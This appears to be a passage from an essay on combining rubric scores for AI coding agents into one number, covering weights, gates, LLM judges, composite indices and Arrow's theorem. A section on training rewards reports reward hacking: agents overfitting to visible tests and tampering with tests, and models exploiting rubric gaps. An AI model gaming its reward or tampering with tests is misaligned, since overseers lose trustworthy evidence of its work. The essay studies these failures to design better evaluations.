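The average score gap between passing and failing patches was 0.480 for the weakest system and only 0.062 for the strongest. Some of the strongest system's failing patches were near misses, but about 70% passed none of the tests for the fix. Some of those tests may have been too narrow, or the judge may have scored wrong code highly because it looked right. If the judge made that mistake, this kind of score will become less useful as models get better at writing plausible code.

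### Comparing scores with developers' choices

Neither study asked people which patch was better, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (Szych and Schwerk, 2026) included a small comparison by human reviewers. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each made three attempts at a Python program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. The researchers fixed simple errors that stopped the programs from running, then checked them with seven tests and SonarQube, a tool that searches code for known bad patterns. Ten developers then reviewed one program from each model.

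DeepSeek did best on the automatic measures. Its best attempt passed five tests, compared with four for GPT-4.1 and three for Claude. But when asked which program they would choose to work on, six developers picked Claude's, four picked DeepSeek's and none picked GPT-4.1's.

Ten people are too few to show that developers prefer Claude's code to DeepSeek's. If each of them had chosen by tossing a coin, Claude would have received six or more votes about 38% of the time. The researchers also meant to use the attempt from each model that passed the most tests, but they report using Claude's first attempt, which passed two tests, even though its third passed three.

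The study is more useful for showing what automatic measures can miss. SonarQube gave all nine programs an A for security, reliability and maintainability, so those three ratings would have had an effective weight of zero in a weighted score. But the developers complained that GPT-4.1's program had a chaotic structure and hard-coded settings, although the task had asked for settings that were easy to adjust. An open comment box is therefore an easy way to find items that a rubric lacks. Firm conclusions about the score itself need more data, as in METR's maintainer reviews or the comparisons with human votes and grades in SWE-IF and Trace2Eval.

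### When a patch fails the task and still scores high

A rubric with sensible items can still give bad scores if the weights are wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this miscalibrated weighting, one of nine faults described in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. To detect it, they choose a requirement essential to the task and calculate the score of work that fails only that one.

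Here is an invented rubric for the import command:

| Item | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A failed import leaves the database unchanged | 1 | Not met |
| Error messages name the file and line | 3 | Met |
| The patch includes tests | 3 | Met |
| The documentation explains the command | 2 | Met |
| The code passes the linter | 1 | Met |

The patch scores 9 out of 10, although it still leaves the database half full. Raising the first item's weight from 1 to 5 lowers the score only to 9/14, or 0.64. If the designer thinks that is still too high, the item should be a gate or trigger a cap.

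Aich and colleagues examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 played five experts for each task and voted on whether each rubric item was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where weights and votes could be compared, items with fewer "essential" votes tended to have more weight. Because the voters were simulated, the expert who wrote the rubric may have been right in some of these cases.

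On average, work that failed the essential item with the lowest weight could still get 95% of the full score. This is hard to avoid with long rubrics, because failing one of 20 equally weighted items lowers the score by only 5%.

Reading the items won't reveal the problem. When the researchers moved weight from essential items to others without changing the wording, 16 of their 17 general measures of rubric quality didn't change. Asking a language model to find faults in a rubric is also unreliable. In a separate test with other planted faults, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. It is much simpler to calculate the score that remains after each essential failure, which takes one subtraction per item.

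### When the score becomes a training reward

When a score is used only for evaluation, a patch exploits a flaw in the rubric mostly by accident. Such exploits are much more likely when the score is used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a score serves as the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. If some points are easy to get without doing the task, the model tends to learn to get them that way.

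Suppose the reward is the weighted mean with the original weights. On a hard task, a serious attempt to fix the bug succeeds 20% of the time and scores 0.95. The rest of the time it breaks things and scores 0.10, so the average is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27. A patch that only adds a tidy comment gets 0.15 for scope and 0.10 for the build, as an empty patch would. If the judge gives it 0.6 for quality, that adds 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, for a total of 0.40. Because this is higher than the average for serious attempts, training on this reward would teach the model to write comments instead of fixing the bug.

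Other items have similar loopholes. An item for error handling can encourage checks for errors that can't occur, and a limit on changed lines can encourage incomplete fixes.

If correctness is a gate, the comment scores zero and the serious attempts average 0.19. But when every attempt at a task fails, they all score zero, and the model can't learn which of them came closest. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose training reward gives failed attempts partial credit for the tests they pass. The reward also uses a model's evaluation and has rules against writing invalid code, bypassing the intended logic and weakening tests. The report attributes shorter runs and a higher pass rate on repair tasks to the whole system, so we can't tell how much the partial credit contributed.

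Rewards based only on tests have loopholes too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reviewed what agents did during coding tasks, after the researchers had closed obvious leaks in the environment. In 30% of runs, the agent fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see, and in 3.7% it tampered with tests. Agents resolved 51.6% of tasks in the first group of runs and 47.3% in the second, compared with 60.0% overall, so the shortcuts didn't seem to help. But the lower figures could also arise because agents take shortcuts mostly on hard tasks. The researchers still added a monitoring system, because better models may find shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

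With a rubric as the reward, a model can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. A better judge helps only with the mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a model exploiting gaps in a rubric for medical answers. The researchers trained a model using a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

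The reversal is striking, although judges without a rubric can be wrong too. The same could easily happen with code. A rubric that gives credit for tests, error handling and documentation but doesn't penalize unnecessary complexity would reward a model for making every patch longer.

To study the judge's mistakes, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases so that they could see when a model started to exploit them. In ordinary training, several biases may act at once, which makes gaming much harder to recognise.

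*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a practical way to monitor gaming. The reward is a weighted mean of yes-or-no items. Every 20 training steps, the researchers grade the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If, for example, the training judge's average rises from 0.60 to 0.85 while the stronger judge's rises from 0.58 to 0.62, the real improvement is probably closer to 0.04 than to 0.25. The researchers also track the share of items that the training judge passes and the stronger one rejects, which shows where the problem is. Both judges use the same rubric, so this can't detect a missing item. People have to look at some of the work without the rubric to find what it omits.

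The method leaves out a random subset of the rubric items at each training step so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. The two approaches can work together. Random omission makes it harder to exploit one badly written item, but it can't add a requirement that the whole rubric lacks.

Developers can optimize for a benchmark without training on its tasks, by choosing methods that raise the score. This is a reasonable worry about FrontierCode, since Cognition builds both the benchmark and coding models. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company made SWE-2 by further training an existing model, Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning, which raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 by 5.8 points.

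SWE-2's score fell sharply on FrontierCode 2.0, but Kimi K3's fell slightly more, which left SWE-2 ahead by 6.2 points. The gain from training therefore carried over to different and harder tasks, which suggests that SWE-2's drop wasn't a result of Cognition tuning it to the old version. Cognition designed both versions, so they could share a bias towards its models. But the gain was similar on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark from another group, where training raised the score from 21.5% to 27.3%. These results suggest that most of the improvement was real.

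## One number or several: the arguments

Statisticians who compare countries have argued for decades about whether to combine their measurements. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes two camps. Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real and that it gets people's attention. Non-aggregators would publish a good set of measurements without combining them, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. Both positions apply equally to AI systems that write code.

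### Why a single number is hard to avoid

Suppose a team must choose between two coding agents. Agent X completes 70% of its tasks with an average quality of 0.5, and agent Y completes 60% with an average quality of 0.8. The team distrusts scoring formulas, so it looks at the figures and picks X. Under a weighted mean, that choice makes sense only if correctness counts more than three times as much as quality, because X is 0.10 ahead on correctness and 0.30 behind on quality.

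A month later, the team chooses between two other agents. It prefers one that completes 62% of tasks with a quality of 0.7 to one that completes 70% with a quality of 0.6. This choice implies that correctness counts less than 1.25 times as much as quality, so no set of weights fits both decisions. The team may have had a good reason, such as a different kind of project. But it never wrote any weights down, so it probably won't notice the conflict.

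The best argument for explicit weights is that people who refuse to state them still make trade-offs, only less consistently. The argument has limits, because one choice reveals only a range of possible weights, and nobody needs weights to choose an agent that is better on every criterion. A team could also choose the agent with the highest pass rate and use quality only to break ties, which is a clear rule but not a weighted mean.

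Software is less able than a team of people to work with several separate scores. A program that picks the best of 16 patches must at least be able to rank them, and reinforcement learning usually needs a number for each attempt. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) credit the text-matching score BLEU with making it possible to train and optimise translation systems automatically. Developers could have looked at fluency and accuracy separately, but an optimiser needs a rule for whether a change that improves one and harms the other counts as progress.

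A total can also be more reliable than its parts. If five items measure the same quality and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.20, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.09. This benefit disappears if the items measure different things, because an error in the quality score doesn't usefully cancel an error in the build check.

### When a sum matches what a person wants

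According to the OECD handbook, an additive score can represent a person's preferences if and only if, for every pair of criteria, the amount of one they would give up to gain some of the other does not depend on the levels of the remaining criteria. The handbook calls this a very strong condition. The result is a theorem from decision analysis that requires at least three criteria and some technical assumptions.

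Suppose a maintainer compares two patches that both work. One scores 0.9 on quality and 0.5 on scope, and the other scores 0.4 and 1.0. The maintainer prefers the first because readable code matters more than a few unnecessary edits. If neither patch worked, the maintainer would throw both away and wouldn't care which was more readable.

No additive score can represent both attitudes. The two patches in each pair are equally correct, so correctness adds the same amount to both totals, and the first patch must lead by the same margin whether the code works or not. Changing the weights or replacing the raw scores with curved scales doesn't help. A gate helps because it removes the broken patches, and the remaining ones can be ranked by their sums.

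The condition is easier to meet for code that partly works. Suppose quality matters half as much when half the tests pass. A weighted mean can't represent this because it gives quality the same value however many tests pass, but multiplying correctness by quality can. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so these preferences still meet the condition as long as no score is zero. The designer can keep an additive structure and give up only the fixed weights on the raw scores.

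Faults that interact are a harder problem. The handbook's example is acid pollution, where several substances together do more harm to plants than the sum of their separate effects. Security flaws can interact in the same way. One part of a web program might accept any text a user types, while another builds database commands from whatever text it receives. Either flaw may be harmless if the other part is sound, but together they can let an attacker control the database. A sum would deduct marks for two small faults, so the designer needs a separate item for the combination, ideally a test that tries the attack.

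Among patches that work, criteria such as readability, documentation and scope probably come close enough to meeting the condition for a weighted mean to be useful, but they don't when patches that don't work are included.

### What a total hides

The condition concerns one person's preferences, but a published score has many readers. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) criticises indices whose producers can choose almost any components and weights, limited only by the available data. He contrasts them with gross domestic product, which uses market prices as weights and whose method economists have long debated. Most weighted code scores are closer to the indices he criticises, since nothing comparable to a market sets the weight of readability.

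Ravallion doubts that one set of weights could suit every country, or even every person within a country. Access to a school, for example, is worth more to a household with children. Software projects differ at least as much. A researcher who will delete a script tomorrow has little reason to care about its structure, while a bank may have to maintain its payment code for 20 years, so the two need different weights.

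Very different sets of scores can also add up to the same total. In the OECD handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four, so both total 24. Their geometric means differ, at 2.14 and 6, but other very different sets of scores can have the same geometric mean.

Averaging a benchmark's scores over tasks can also hide differences between models. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) imagine two models that both average 50 out of 100. One scores 50 on every task and may never produce anything useful. The other scores 100 on half of the tasks and zero on the rest, so it writes perfect code half the time.

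Combining several criteria into one number can also create unintended trade-offs. Ravallion calculated how much income per person the 2010 version of the Human Development Index treated as equal in value to an extra year of life expectancy. The amount was about $0.50 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. He doubts that the index's creators intended this, and thinks they never checked.

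Decimals add to the problem, because the weights aren't precise enough to support them. With the original weights, patch A scores 0.775. Moving 0.05 of weight from correctness to quality lowers that to 0.745, and few designers could defend choosing 0.25 for quality over 0.30. Even the second decimal is therefore a matter of taste. Country rankings have a similar problem. Ravallion cites an analysis of the World Bank's Doing Business Index in which Georgia ranked 18th, with a 95% interval from 11th to 59th. The countries at the very top and bottom were much easier to place than those in the middle.

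Rankings often barely change when the weights do, as defenders can point out, but a small change can still matter if a decision magnifies it. The World Bank has allocated cheap loans using a version of one index that gives extra weight to governance. This version has a correlation of 0.96 with the equally weighted one. Yet Ravallion estimates that switching between them would change the allocation by at least 20% for 31 of 77 countries, because the allocation formula responds strongly to small differences. A company that sends all its work to the top-ranked coding agent magnifies small differences even more.

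### Two models that an average would confuse

*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra et al., 2026) provides a good test of these arguments. The benchmark has 100 integration tasks, in which an agent connects several services into a working system, and 100 observability tasks, in which it finds and fixes a production failure from logs and chat messages. Eleven models tried every task three times. Tests determine whether an attempt passes, and a language model separately grades it against a rubric that engineers wrote for the task. The leaderboard uses only the pass rate.

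On the integration tasks, Kimi K2 Instruct scored 75.0% on the rubrics but passed only 18.3% of its attempts. Grok 4 passed 36.3%. The paper doesn't state Grok's overall rubric score in figures, but it does give both models' scores for robustness, which covers things like input validation and error handling:

| Model | Pass rate | Robustness | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 18.3% | 72.1% | 45.2% |
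| Grok 4 | 36.3% | 46.4% | 41.4% |

Grok succeeds twice as often as Kimi, which matters to a buyer who wants integrations that work without supervision. Kimi might still be the better choice if engineers will repair the failures anyway, provided its failed code really is close to working. A buyer who saw only the average in the last column would miss this difference and conclude that the models are similar, with Kimi slightly better. Grok leads once the pass rate has more than about 59% of the weight, but the average would then mislead the buyer whose engineers repair failures.

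Kottamasu and colleagues think Kimi's failures cluster around specific verification steps, with few fundamental gaps, which would make the code easy to repair. But the judge may also have given credit to code that only looked right, as judges in other studies have done. Most of Kimi's 72.1% for robustness comes from failed attempts, which must have averaged at least 66% even if every passing attempt earned full marks.

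They also cite Grok as a model that passes tests with fragile code. The published averages don't establish this, because Grok's robustness score includes the almost two-thirds of its attempts that failed. A buyer needs the average robustness of only the passing attempts.

A gate would use that figure. If failed attempts score zero and passing ones get their robustness score, Kimi can't score above 18.3%. Grok would beat that if its passing attempts averaged more than about 50% on robustness, which seems likely because passing attempts usually do better on rubrics than failing ones. A single number can therefore rank the two models sensibly here, but only for a buyer who wants finished work.

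Even the leaderboard's pass rate averages two quite different abilities, integration and observability. Grok 4 scores 21.0% overall, with 36.3% on integration and 5.7% on observability. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 15.8% overall, with 11.7% on integration and 20.0% on observability. Anyone who chose a model for diagnosing production failures by overall rank would pick Grok, which succeeds less than a third as often as DeepSeek on observability. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but an average can mislead in the same way about newer ones.

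### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't show

Critics of combined scores sometimes cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of at least three candidates into one overall ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can work for every possible set of rankings and also meet these conditions:

- If every voter prefers X to Y, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
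- The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The OECD handbook applies the theorem to composite indicators by replacing voters with criteria and candidates with countries. It concludes that no perfect way of combining the criteria can exist.

Averaging ranks shows what goes wrong. The Doing Business Index did this with ten component rankings. Suppose three criteria rank coding agents X and Y, and then agents Z and W join the comparison:

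| Criterion | Two agents, best first | Four agents, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | X, Y | X, Y, Z, W |
| Scope | X, Y | X, Y, Z, W |
| Quality | Y, X | Y, Z, W, X |
| **Average rank of X** | **1.33** | **2.00** |
| **Average rank of Y** | **1.67** | **1.67** |

X leads at first, but adding the new agents puts Y ahead, although X and Y haven't changed. The new agents are worse than Y on every criterion. They affect the result only because their quality falls between Y's and X's, which makes the quality gap between Y and X look larger.

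With a weighted mean of numerical scores, adding Z and W can't reverse X's lead over Y, because that lead depends only on the scores of X and Y. The theorem doesn't apply because the mean uses the size of each difference, which a ranking leaves out.

A weighted score assumes that the sizes of gains on different criteria are comparable. Someone must be able to judge, for example, that a gain of 0.1 on quality is worth half as much as a gain of 0.1 on correctness. People make such comparisons in swing weighting, so the assumption can be reasonable. It isn't reasonable if a judge's grades show only which patch is better, not by how much. Designers can also lose the benefit of a weighted score by rescaling each criterion so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1, because adding a new system can then change the other systems' scores.

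Arrow's condition that no single voter may decide the outcome also matters less for criteria, because readability and test results don't have the claim to equal treatment that people have. A leaderboard that ranks models by pass rate alone is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, but it may still be sensible. Arrow's theorem is therefore a good reason to avoid combining ranks but a poor reason to reject weighted scores.

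### Two earlier scores for code

Software engineers have tried combined scores before. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, tells the history of a well-known one. In 1992 Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister took some small Hewlett-Packard systems, asked engineers to rate how maintainable each was, and calculated 40 measurements of the code. They then used regression to find a formula that fitted the ratings:

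171 − 5.2 ln(HV) − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln(LOC) + 50 sin(√(2.46 COM))

HV is Halstead Volume, a measure of size based on the symbols in the code. CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. LOC is the number of lines, and COM is the percentage of comment lines. Microsoft added a version of the formula to its Visual Studio programming tool in 2007. This version dropped COM and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100, but kept the other constants.

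The formula contains some odd trade-offs. Even if Halstead Volume stays the same, doubling the average number of lines lowers the original index by 16.2 × ln 2 = 11.2 points, as much as raising average complexity by 49. This trade-off came from fitting a curve to a small number of C and Pascal programs, not from an engineer's choice.

Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser had used the index for four years as consultants when they wrote *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (2007). Their main complaint was that a low value didn't show what was wrong or how to fix it, so developers dismissed it. They also objected to averaging complexity over a whole system. If 99 functions have a complexity of 1 and another has 101, the average is 2, and the one function likely to cause trouble lowers the index by 0.23 points. They conceded that the index was better than knowing nothing.

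It may not be better than counting lines. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, compared several measures with human judgements of 304 Java files. Each file had ratings from at least three experts. The table shows how well each measure separated maintainable files from unmaintainable ones (0.5 is no better than guessing):

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model trained on these ratings | 0.97 |
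| CodeScene's Code Health | 0.95 |
| Number of lines | 0.95 |
| Microsoft's Maintainability Index | 0.89 |
| SonarQube's estimated repair time | 0.86 |
| SonarQube's repair time relative to file size | 0.60 |

Microsoft's formula did worse than line count, which is one of its inputs. The result for Code Health deserves some caution because two of the researchers work for CodeScene and the third had been an intern there. But they had no obvious reason to favour line count, which did as well as their own product. Code Health is also a combined score, built from 25 known design problems, so the study doesn't show that combining measures is always a mistake. Developers can also use Code Health to see what to fix, which they can't do with a line count.

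Weights based on a natural unit such as minutes are easier to interpret than points, but they still depend on accurate estimates, as SonarQube's poor result illustrates. SonarQube converts every fault into estimated repair time, then divides the total by the estimated time to write the file. One five-line class had three minor faults, with an estimated repair time of 35 minutes. Because the file was so short, this came to 23% of the estimated writing time and earned a grade of D, although the experts considered the file maintainable.

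CodeBLEU, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares generated code with a reference solution in four ways. It uses ordinary BLEU and a version of BLEU that gives programming keywords five times the weight of other words, then compares the code's syntax and how values pass between variables. The recommended weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, in that order.

To test it, ten programmers rated the output of three or four systems on each of three tasks. The table shows the correlation between the systems' average scores and their human ratings:

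| Score | Writing code from a description | Translating Java to C# | Fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Keyword-weighted BLEU | 0.960 | 0.934 | 0.985 |
| Syntax | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Data flow | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Total with recommended weights | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

On every task, at least one component beat both totals. But the best component was syntax on the first two tasks and keyword-weighted BLEU on the third, so the total does fairly well without anyone having to know which component to trust. With only three or four systems per task, these small differences are weak evidence.

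The high correlations are also weak evidence about individual programs. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the average of some numbers but returns the wrong variable. It scores 95.47 for BLEU and 100 for syntax. With the recommended weights, those two components give it at least 49.5 points out of 100, whatever it scores on the others.

Later studies found the same weakness. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 between CodeBLEU and the pass rate, but the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped considerably. In *CodeBERTScore* (2023), CodeBLEU's correlation with functional correctness was only 0.18 to 0.50 across four programming languages. Evtikhiev and colleagues compared six such metrics, including CodeBLEU, with developers' grades. On a set of Python one-liners, a gap of less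 than 5 points between two models didn't reliably show which one people would prefer. On longer programs with a rigid structure, a gap of 2 points was enough.

People adopted both scores because the formulas were convenient, kept the constants, and used the scores for decisions that the small original tests couldn't support.

### Options in between

A benchmark can take a middle course between a single number and a full table of scores. FrontierCode, for example, uses gates for essential requirements and a weighted score for the rest. The objection is that the designer decides which faults disqualify a patch for everyone. A missing audit log may rule out a patch for a bank and be irrelevant to a prototype. The benchmark should also publish the pass rate and the quality of the passing work separately.

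Another option is a profile, which shows the score on each criterion beside the total. It would have shown the APEX-SWE buyer the difference between Kimi and Grok. But many readers will look only at the total. Ravallion notes that country rankings attract media attention while the variables and weights behind them rarely get the same scrutiny. A long profile also leaves readers to combine the figures in their heads, so the weights are hidden again. Three or four criteria are probably as many as most people can compare.

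Benchmarks can also replace exact ranks with groups. The researchers who calculated Georgia's interval recommended this for countries, with groups wide enough that the best and worst members clearly differ. Grouping avoids false precision, but its sharp boundaries can put two nearly identical systems in different groups.

A plot of undominated systems needs no weights at all. It keeps only the systems that no other system matches or beats on every criterion. If the criteria are the pass rates on APEX-SWE's two kinds of task, just two of the 11 models remain:

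| Model | Integration | Observability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.3% | 31.7% |

This result lets a buyer ignore the other nine models without deciding how much either ability matters. However, the 1.4-point gap on integration could easily be due to chance with 100 tasks, so Opus 4.5 may not belong on the list.

The method also gets weaker with every added criterion. Suppose the buyer wants agents that finish in fewer steps, and adds the average number of steps on integration tasks as a criterion. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Instruct then join the list, bringing it to five of the 11 models. Kimi K2 Instruct is last on the leaderboard but takes the fewest steps, 19.2 on average. Kottamasu and colleagues attribute this to the model acting before it has enough context, so the plot counts a fault as the model's one advantage.

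Finally, a benchmark can publish the result of every item for every attempt and let readers set their own weights. The OECD has done something similar with its Better Life Index, and Ravallion thinks other indices could easily do the same. Changing the weights can change a ranking a lot. In a *Newsweek* ranking of the world's best countries, he found that Finland fell from 1st to 17th when all the weight was on health, and China rose from 66th to 13th when it was all on economic dynamism.

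Reweighting is the best answer to the complaint that users have different needs, but it also lets sellers pick weights that favor their own models. With the two APEX-SWE scores above, Kimi's developer could rank it ahead of Grok by giving robustness 42% of the weight, which doesn't sound unreasonable. Publishing full item results can also help developers tune their models to the benchmark. Withholding the wording of the items reduces that risk, but then readers can't tell what they are weighting. The default weights still matter because many people will never change them. They should be fixed before any models are run, and anyone who advertises a result under other weights should report the default result beside it.
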